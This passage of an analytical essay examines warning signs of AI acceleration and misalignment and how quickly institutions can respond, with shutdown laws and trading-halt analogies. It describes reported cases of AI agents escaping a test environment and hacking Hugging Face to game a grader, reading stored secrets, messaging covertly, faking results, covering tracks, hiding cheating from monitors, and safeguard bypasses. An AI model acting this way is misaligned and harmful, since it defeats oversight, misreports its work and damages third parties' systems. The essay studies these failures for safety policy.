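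The speed-up was hard to see from outside. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that someone looking only at the public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. That conclusion was untenable once the unreleased models were included. Some specialists had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for instance, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

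Anthropic published an estimate that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report, so the public learned of it roughly a year after it began. A similar delay could matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion. In the model that reaches a tenfold pace 15 months after full automation, the pace doubles after about eight months. If people again needed a year to confirm the doubling, they would confirm it about five months after the pace had risen tenfold. This comparison is probably too pessimistic, because a tenfold change is much easier to see than a twofold one. But it suggests that people cannot wait for evidence that satisfies everyone.

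Even METR's result is open to doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders cannot judge the result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. This is a real drawback of transparency, and it means that companies may have the best reason to withhold the most convincing evidence of acceleration.

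Companies can misjudge their own evidence too. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from automated research and found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. It relied on a small staff survey and did not account for the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI did all of it. Six months later METR concluded that this speedup was probably happening.

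Google DeepMind's figures show how a company could miss a smaller change. Its internal index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report. This 30% increase in the monthly rate was not statistically significant, so the company could fairly report that it had found no significant speed-up, even though it could not rule one out.

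### The Hugging Face incident

Signs of misalignment are much easier to find than signs of acceleration. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven indicators that people might be losing control, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and reports that all seven have already appeared in experiments or in everyday use. It is harder to tell which of many small misdeeds matter. Recent models are also becoming harder to oversee.

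In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, running the agents in a closed environment with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They did so mainly to learn how an automated grader would score their test, so that they could fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's August technical report.

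| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have compromised an internal system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 or 9 July | The activity that leads to the attack begins |
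| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring detects suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's report gives a start date of 8 July, while the timeline in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) begins on 9 July. On either date, OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its agents had attacked another company, and did so only after the victim had made the attack public. The alert of 19 July concerned other activity, and staff found the connection the next day, when they came across stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company.

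The missed warnings are more troubling than that delay. Staff noticed something wrong three times before the attack but misjudged what it meant. In June they correctly traced the alert to a test and concluded that the test could continue. In July they found a serious compromise, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing within two days. The leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not yet understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

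The agents' misalignment was also visible in their reasoning, where they wrote openly about trying to deceive the grader. After the incident, OpenAI ran the automated reviewer from its public products on some of the recorded sessions and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Nobody had turned the reviewer on during the tests. According to Reuters, as cited in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, OpenAI did not monitor models under evaluation by default.

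This is encouraging in one respect, since a company can correct neglect fairly easily, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. But the agents were hiding their cheating from a grading program and made little effort to hide it from people. A more careful AI might not leave such obvious evidence. Automated reviewers can also be misled. Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who led an outside investigation of the incident, found that the AI used to analyse the agents' records was often swayed by the agents' reasoning. The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Wijk called it "very credulous".

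### What the outsider saw

Hugging Face did much better than OpenAI. Its own monitoring, which uses AI to pick out real threats from routine noise, caught the intrusion within days. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This supports the objection that AI will speed up the detection of danger as well as the danger itself. But the attack took place over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a person within minutes on any day.

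The activity at Hugging Face also ended without a catastrophe. OpenAI (2026) said that Hugging Face's staff and agents "detected and stopped the activity" on their systems, but they probably deserve only part of the credit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the runs behind the activity had already ended by the morning of 12 July, which helps to explain why activity fell. It would be unwise to count on runs ending in time if this happens again.

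When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know which model was responsible or whether a criminal was directing it. Only OpenAI had the records needed to answer those questions. An outsider can therefore raise an alarm without knowing which system to switch off.

Outsiders also have nothing to notice unless an AI's actions harm or at least disturb them. If an AI quietly influenced the training of its successor, no other company's alarms would go off. Even public activity can go unnoticed. CBS News's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages on an obscure German wiki since May. Outside researchers found roughly 18,000 of the messages, but only after the attack on Hugging Face had become public.

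On 19 July, agents also gained extensive access to OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including some credentials for the company's security monitoring, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI caught this activity the same day, but detection might have taken much longer if an AI had disabled the monitoring first.

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a scale of warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work. Level 4 includes cases that combine three or more indicators with strategic concealment and measurable harm. The July incident fits much of that description, although it happened in testing, not in a product. Only level 5 is higher than level 4, and by then people might already be unable to recover. The scale measures severity but doesn't indicate how much time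 remains before things get worse.

### Warning shots

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot for us and the world", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Many people who are fairly relaxed about losing control of AI expect limited failures like this to come first, while people can still act, and to prompt a serious response. That works only if such a failure happens and people understand it and fix its cause.

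**There may be no warning shot.** As Yudkowsky argues, an AI may have reason not to act until it can hide everything it is doing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait, so they are evidence against this worry for the models of mid-2026. They are weaker evidence about a model that understands its situation better and has read about what happened to them.

**People may misread an incident.** Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with leading commercial models, but they refused to analyse it because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company then switched to a Chinese open-weight model. ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs a council that advises the US president on science and technology, responded by arguing that safety restrictions were putting American models at a disadvantage.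 Nobody yet knew that OpenAI's models were responsible for the attack. The refusals did hamper the defenders, but Sacks's argument did not address the larger problem, which was that a developer had lost track of its own agents.

**People may explain it away.** In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Mowshowitz complains that many people dismissed the incident as a marketing stunt. It would have been an odd stunt, since it embarrassed OpenAI and led to official investigations. But AI companies do benefit when people believe their products are powerful, so the suspicion will probably return with every incident. People can also dismiss the incident, with better reason, because the tests were unusual. The agents had some of their safeguards off, and some had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software of its public products could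 reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the test more than a hundredfold. That is a reason to expect fewer such incidents among customers, but developers will go on testing models with the safeguards off.

**Developers may fix individual weaknesses but not the underlying problem.** On 5 and 6 July OpenAI closed the weaknesses that its agents had used, and by 8 July other agents had found a new one. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI employee told *TIME* that models had escaped before and that the company always tried to patch the holes, but nobody could patch everything "a creative AI can do". Researchers quoted in Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents.

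A repair of this kind at least leaves the misbehaviour visible the next time, but some repairs could hide it. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating. The model might learn not to cheat, or it might learn to cheat without mentioning it, and both would earn the same reward. Recorded incidents would fall in either case, and the developer might conclude that the problem was solved. A fall in reported misbehaviour just after a fix is therefore weak evidence that a model has become safer.

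### The case for expecting many small failures

The best reason for optimism is that AI has failed in public so often. In May 2026, two months before the attack, METR published a *Frontier Risk Report* on the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, such as by faking results or covering their tracks. After the attack, Anthropic checked its own tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. In one case, the model stopped after identifying the target as real. Meta reported a similar incident.

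There are good reasons to expect this pattern to continue. Developers train many models, and the less capable ones will probably misbehave clumsily before a more capable one can do it well. Each model also runs in thousands of copies under different conditions, and a plot would stay hidden only if every copy able to reveal it kept it secret. About 1,200 agents took part in the exchanges that led to the Hugging Face attack, and they left more than 70,000 messages and files. Conspiracies among people tend to leak even with far fewer members than that.

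This argument suggests that a large failure without any precursor is unlikely, at least while models hide their misbehavior as poorly as they do now. But people may not respond to the precursors well enough to prevent a large failure. The 44 incidents were public in May, and OpenAI had further warnings of its own, yet the attack still happened. Learning from small failures also works only if the lessons apply to stronger models.

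The published record is probably also incomplete. Anthropic found its three cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, so a company that reports no incidents may not have searched for any. Reporting was still voluntary in the United States when Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for a legal requirement after the attack. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, with enough access to run the models and study how training produced the behaviour. These investigations would do more than another patch to show whether a failure was a rare event or a sign of a common problem.

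On balance, the events of 2026 suggest that small failures come first and that some people notice them. But OpenAI did not change its conduct much until a warning involved another company, and the next failure on that scale may not be as harmless.

### A loss without an event

All of these signs depend on something going visibly wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes a way of losing control without any particular visible failure. It starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. Even people who cannot vote have some influence, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to carry out orders.

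If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, institutions would no longer need people to do it. Companies would replace their staff because their competitors were doing so. As wages shrank, governments would get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, which would give them more reason to please the companies. AI would also produce much of the news and entertainment that shapes people's opinions. These changes could reinforce one another, since economic power influences politics, politics sets the rules for the economy, and culture affects what people think is worth resisting. Eventually people might be unable to change course, even though no AI had rebelled and no single decision had seemed unreasonable.

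In the slow capture that Gruetzemacher describes, people lose the skills to run things themselves. In this scenario they would also lose their bargaining power. Even people who still knew how to run a power station would have little influence if nobody needed them to run it.

The Institute for Security and Technology also expects loss of control to emerge gradually, but its warning levels are based mostly on the number of incidents, and a gradual loss might produce very few. People could instead track slow-moving figures, such as the share of national income paid in wages or the share of important decisions that AI makes without human approval. Neither has an obvious danger level. If the wage share fell from 60% to 50% over ten years, economists could still disagree a decade later about whether AI was the cause.

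One objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that people can keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but they own property and vote, and politicians take great care not to offend them. This shows that one group within a society can keep its influence without being useful. It is weaker evidence about a society in which almost nobody is needed, because the people who uphold pensioners' rights, in the courts and the civil service, do work that the state depends on.

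Another objection is that machines have replaced human work for centuries while ordinary people gained influence. When farm machinery displaced labourers, though, many found work in factories and offices, where employers needed them just as much. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* applies only if AI becomes better than people at almost everything, including whatever new work appears.

Well-aligned AI would also help. A voter with an honest AI adviser could ask which policies would leave ordinary people with less influence in 20 years, and get a better answer than any expert can give today. The problem would then be much less likely to go unnoticed. But knowing about a problem is often not enough to stop it. A company that understood how it was contributing to the problem would still lose business if it alone kept its human staff.

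It is also debatable whether the outcome would count as a loss of control over AI. If a few owners could still stop the AI systems, everyone else would have lost power to those owners. Control over AI would be lost only if the owners could not stop the systems either, perhaps because they no longer understood the systems or because stopping them would ruin the owners.

Gradual disempowerment should give people time to respond, but it would also make them less able to reverse it. They would need to act on the early figures, while those were still open to dispute. Societies have dealt with slow dangers before. No single disaster marked the thinning of the ozone layer, but scientists measured it, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. Ozone loss, however, did not make voters or governments less able to act.

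## How quickly people and institutions can respond

Chemists first warned in 1974 that the ozone layer was in danger, and governments agreed to protect it thirteen years later. That was soon enough because the layer thinned slowly. AI that improves or spreads quickly might leave people far less time.

Response time is the sum of the time taken to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision, so speeding up one stage saves at most the time that stage took. If a response takes a year and noticing the problem accounts for two months of it, better monitoring that cuts those two months to a day still leaves a response time of about ten months.

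### How far AI advances during a response

The progress AI makes while people respond equals their response time multiplied by the pace of progress. If progress were ten times as fast as today, AI would make 100 days of progress at today's rate during a ten-day delay, and 20 years of progress during the passage of a law that took two years.

If progress is accelerating, multiplying the length of a response by the pace at its start underestimates how much progress will happen during it. In the model that reaches a tenfold pace 15 months after full automation, the pace doubles after about eight months. If people began a six-month response at that point, multiplying six by two would give 12 months of progress at today's rate. The model gives 21 months, because the pace would rise to about seven times today's by the time they finished.

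Once an incident is under way, the relevant measure of speed is how much the AI can do in an hour, not how fast research is progressing, because an AI that is breaking into computers can do damage without becoming more capable. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 recorded events, and that the company shut the agents out two days after they broke in. If the events were spread evenly over those two days, there were about 370 an hour. At that rate, more than 180 would have happened before an engineer who took half an hour to reach a computer could respond, and over 700 during a two-hour committee meeting.

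Policy delays are better measured in generations of models. If developers release a new generation every six months and a law takes two years, the law takes effect four generations after the models that prompted it. Immediate incidents need a different response, because even a well-designed law cannot stop a break-in already under way. Disconnecting a server within five minutes might stop it, but would do nothing about the next model.

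### Telling the authorities

A government can't decide how to respond to an incident until somebody tells it what has happened. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the reporting deadlines set for AI companies in different places. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's Code of Practice allows two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show another way that they comply with the AI Act.

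These deadlines are short by government standards. Even if AI progress were ten times faster, five days would bring only as much progress as 50 days do now. But five days is a long time during a break-in, and a company can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The people affected by an incident may also not hear about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Rules in California, New York and Brussels are of limited help because they are meant to inform the authorities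 in those places, but an agent can break into a computer in any country.

Somebody in government must also be ready to respond to a warning. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which an AI makes its developer's research ten times as fast. Some employees see the danger but don't know whom to contact, or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, inspectors based inside the companies, and regular drills. It also recommends agreeing in advance on which events would trigger an emergency plan, so that officials don't first have to argue about whether there is an emergency.

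### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The US government showed in June 2026 how fast it could act. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model, including its own staff. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the department reportedly allowed as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

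The department could move this quickly because it did not need a new law. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor, explains that the department most likely relied on export controls, which let it send a single company a letter requiring it to get a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

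The decision was quick, but the facts behind it were disputed. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. David Sacks, giving the government's side, said the technique could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. If that is right, attackers could still get the same capability from other models after the order.

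The organisations with access to Mythos 5 had been using it to protect their own software, and they lost it along with everyone else. The government restored access for a set of American organisations on 26 June. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also causes more false alarms in ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

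The case is good evidence that a government can get a model withdrawn within hours if the model runs on its developer's servers and the developer obeys. It is much weaker evidence about a loss of control over AI, because neither model resisted and no copies were running elsewhere. The order also restricted who could use the models, but not what Anthropic could do with them. By the company's description, it did not forbid American employees to keep using them for AI research, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin.

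The government has not published the rules it would follow next time. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government also had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks, again without publishing criteria or timelines. The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing". Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that in mid-October the public still could not tell which models the government's framework covered. A company that doesn't know what would trigger an order cannot prepare to carry it out, so secrecy may make the next response slower as well as less fair.

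The Atlantic Council article proposes requiring officials to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspend public access to a model. They would send the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The article also recommends including a notice period in the published criteria. Notice protects a company against a hasty mistake, but in a real emergency it would also give the AI more time. An immediate, short-lived order seems a better compromise than a long review beforehand, because officials can reverse a mistaken shutdown but may not be able to undo the harm caused by a late one.

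The table shows how much AI progress, measured in time at today's rate, would happen during some of the delays of 2026 if AI were advancing ten times as fast.

| Delay in 2026 | Length | Progress at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| From the order to the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hours | Days |
| From the break-in at Hugging Face to the agents' expulsion | 2 days | 20 days |
| From the break-in to OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible | 9 days | 3 months |
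| From the withdrawal of Fable 5 to its return | 19 days | 6 months |
| From the Medicare breach to the government's learning of it | About 3 months | About 2½ years |

People acted fastest on systems they ran themselves. The longest delay came when information had to pass from a company to a government. Five delays are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that faster communication would help more than faster switches.

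### A simulated crisis

RAND has tested how American officials might handle a much worse attack. Smith and colleagues ran a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency" four times, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Fifty people took part in all, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They played the president's most senior security advisers.

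At the start of the game, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate.

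In every run the players argued about who had launched the attack, because the answer changed what they should do. If China had launched it, they saw an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks before it spread further. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Acting before identifying the attacker might therefore start a war or drive away a necessary ally, but waiting would give the agents more time.

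The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Shutting down the affected machines was harder. The players doubted that the government could do it on a large scale, and they had no list of what to unplug first. Many of the robots might have come from abroad, in which case the government would need help from foreign manufacturers. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems that everyone would use to coordinate.

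Many players in RAND's exercise thought the United States lacked the means to respond to such an attack. If a rogue AI was behind it, they said, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. Their views are better evidence about American planning in 2025 than about what AI could do. RAND's designers had decided how far the agents would spread, so the players were reacting to a situation that was nearly hopeless from the start. The designers also decided that a week would pass before anyone identified the attackers, so the exercise did not measure response time.

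That week now looks realistic, because OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI had every record it needed and was willing to admit its role. A government facing an AI with no known owner would have neither advantage. The players wanted a way to trace an AI to its origin quickly, and a channel to China that both sides had already used. Both would be fairly cheap to set up, and the case for them doesn't depend on a particular theory of how dangerous AI will become.

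### Whether AI speeds up the defence as well

The main objection to this is that people facing faster AI would have AI of their own, so they would not be limited to today's methods. At Hugging Face, AI did days of analysis in hours. It can also look for weaknesses before an attacker finds them, write the repairs and test them overnight.

AI may shorten the window for correction by more than it speeds up the response, because some stages of the response may not speed up. Suppose the window is 60 days and the response takes 30, with 20 days of technical work and ten days for officials to agree on what to do. If AI shortened the window to six days and made the whole response ten times as fast, the response would take three days and still be in time. But if only the technical work became ten times as fast, it would take two days and the officials would still need ten. The response would then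 take 12 days and miss the window.

How much AI helps defenders depends on the field. Chan and colleagues contrast cybersecurity, where AI can accelerate both attack and defence, with biology, where people still have to manufacture and administer vaccines. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, almost as quickly as an attacker can reach them. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened those eleven months by two days. AI might also shorten the trials and manufacturing, but volunteers would still need time to develop immunity, and billions of people would still need injections.

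Even in cybersecurity, AI helps defenders only if they can use it. The leading commercial models refused to do the work Hugging Face's investigators needed, so the investigators ran an open-weight model on their own machines, which also kept stolen passwords from leaving the company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models. Access is easy to arrange in advance, but finding out during an attack that it is missing is a serious problem, especially outside working hours. The Fable 5 case adds a complication, since a government that shuts down a dangerous model may also be shutting down the best defence against it.

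Defenders also have to be able to trust the AI they use. If a developer's most capable model is misaligned, using it to investigate itself would be unwise, and an older model that the developer trusts more may not be capable enough to find the problem. This is a serious concern mainly when defenders suspect the AI that everyone's defences depend on, rather than a criminal or another company's agent.

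A company that wants to defend itself at an attacker's speed must let AI disconnect servers and block users without human approval. Many companies already let simpler software do this, which seems sensible for small, reversible actions. Letting AI take larger actions, such as shutting down a payment network, would give it the kind of authority that people are worried about losing. The objection that AI also speeds up defence is therefore strong for routine attacks on computers, where AI may well help defenders as much as attackers, but weakest where the response requires vaccines, votes or confidence in the AI itself.

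### Laws that would create a shutdown power

Legislators could speed up the response by deciding in advance who may order a shutdown and how a company would carry it out. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

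Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill under which companies would report serious incidents within 15 days, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the earnings condition would exempt a new model until the year after its release, although people understand new models least.

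The first condition would become less strict over time. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $33 million next year and $11 million the year after. The largest developers would still be covered because they keep building bigger models, but smaller companies could soon match today's dangerous systems without reaching the threshold. At ten times today's pace, the cost would fall by two thirds about every five weeks.

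Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, and cited the attack as an example of what the bill was for. But the reporting requirement excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, whereas the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything, which may explain the mismatch. The exclusion of unreleased systems matters more for the argument about speed, because a company might never release AI that does AI research.

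The FRONTIER Act, another bill from the same month, comes closer to addressing that problem. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Neither bill was law by late November. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, though Lieu hoped it would pass before the current Congress ends in January. If it passed in December, the department would have 90 days, until about March 2027, to write the rules. That would be eight months after the bill's introduction. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, those eight months would bring more than six years of progress at today's pace. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Saxena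 reports that a House committee had approved eleven other AI bills in July and that none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Jay Obernolte, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called it "a frustratingly slow process".

Laws are slow to pass, but the government can use existing ones quickly. The Commerce Department used long-standing export-control powers to withdraw Fable 5 in an evening. The months Congress spends passing a law now would therefore matter little if it finished before an emergency.

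### Responses that need no decision

Stock exchanges use software that can pause trading without waiting for a person to decide. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered much of the loss within minutes. Automated trading helped drive prices down faster than people could understand what was happening. The fall stopped after an exchange's software paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds.

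After this "flash crash", regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares and tightened the rules for the whole market. If the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls 7% in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. Nobody has to work out who is selling or why before trading stops. Trading stopped under this rule four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and resumed each time.

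A comparable rule for AI might require that if an agent gets out of a test environment, all similar tests stop until someone outside the team approves a restart. Such a rule might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because someone other than the people at OpenAI who wanted the test results would have decided when to resume testing.

AI developers already have a looser version of this in their frontier safety policies. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, these policies state beforehand what a company will do if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. For example, a framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can trigger limits on further development or release. Unlike an exchange, though, the company usually runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy.

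A trading halt also gives people slack, or spare time to find out what went wrong. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Jackson, of RAND, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little slack for catching errors. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents common because companies are adding them to systems that already have these features. In a survey Jackson cites, only one in five companies expanding their use of AI said they had a mature way of governing agents. If that is typical, a mandatory pause would often give people their first chance to think about what went wrong.

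The comparison with stock exchanges fails in several ways. An exchange can base a halt on share prices, which everyone agrees on and the exchange can observe. Loss of control has no such measure, and a misaligned AI might learn what triggers a halt and avoid triggering it. An exchange also owns the machines used for trading, while copies of an AI may be running on machines its developer can't reach. And an AI might use a pause to hide, making it harder to find afterward, whereas a market is the same when it reopens after 15 minutes.

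False alarms would also do more harm. A 15-minute halt is a nuisance to traders, but a halt to AI that runs hospitals or power grids could hurt people, and after several false alarms operators would be tempted to raise the threshold. Automatic halts are therefore best suited to testing, when stopping an AI does little more than delay a project. They would have to work before an AI escaped, because recovery afterwards depends on quite different methods.

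### Whether deliberate steering matters so much

Some people doubt that it would be a disaster if events moved faster than people and institutions could respond. Nobody planned the spread of farming, the growth of cities or the Industrial Revolution, and civilisation survived them all. People adapted through many small adjustments, such as moving to find work or copying a neighbour who had solved a problem. If deliberate planning has contributed so little to survival, having no time for it may not matter much.

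This objection targets the last step of Grace, Young and Hart's argument, that a future people have no part in choosing is likely to be bad. The objection is right that much of what keeps people safe does not come from governments or plans. But unplanned adjustments take time too. Families that left farms for factories often did so over a generation, and at ten times the pace they would have had about three years. Such adjustments also tended to serve human needs because people made them. AI outside human control could adapt quickly and well to its own purposes, which would not help people.

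Deliberate choices have also mattered in a few cases where a mistake could have been catastrophic. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The Soviet leadership might not have retaliated anyway, so nobody knows how much depended on Petrov. But a civilisation that has managed for centuries without much deliberate control can still need it badly in a crisis. Our survival so far is weak evidence against this, because if our civilisation had destroyed itself, we would not be here to discuss the question.

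The objection does show that a response can be fast even when governments are slow. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents without waiting for a law, an official order or even an explanation. It could do so because it had its own monitoring and still controlled its servers.

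## How concentration of AI development affects correction

Very few organisations control the most capable AI in the way that Hugging Face controlled its own servers. They may control computing power, the best models, knowledge of what the models can do, or the authority to stop them.

To correct a dangerous AI, somebody has to know about the danger, somebody has to have the right to order a stop, and somebody has to be able to reach the machines. These can be different people. Amazon owns many of the chips that run Anthropic's models but doesn't decide how Anthropic trains them. METR's staff learned a good deal about Anthropic's unreleased models but could not have halted one. The US Commerce Department had the authority to get two models withdrawn in June 2026, although it and Anthropic disagreed about what the models could do. Correction will be slow if the knowledge, authority and access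 are split among organisations that don't trust one another, and it may not happen at all if one company has all three and would rather continue.

### Who has the chips and the best models

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter. All Chinese companies together have just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

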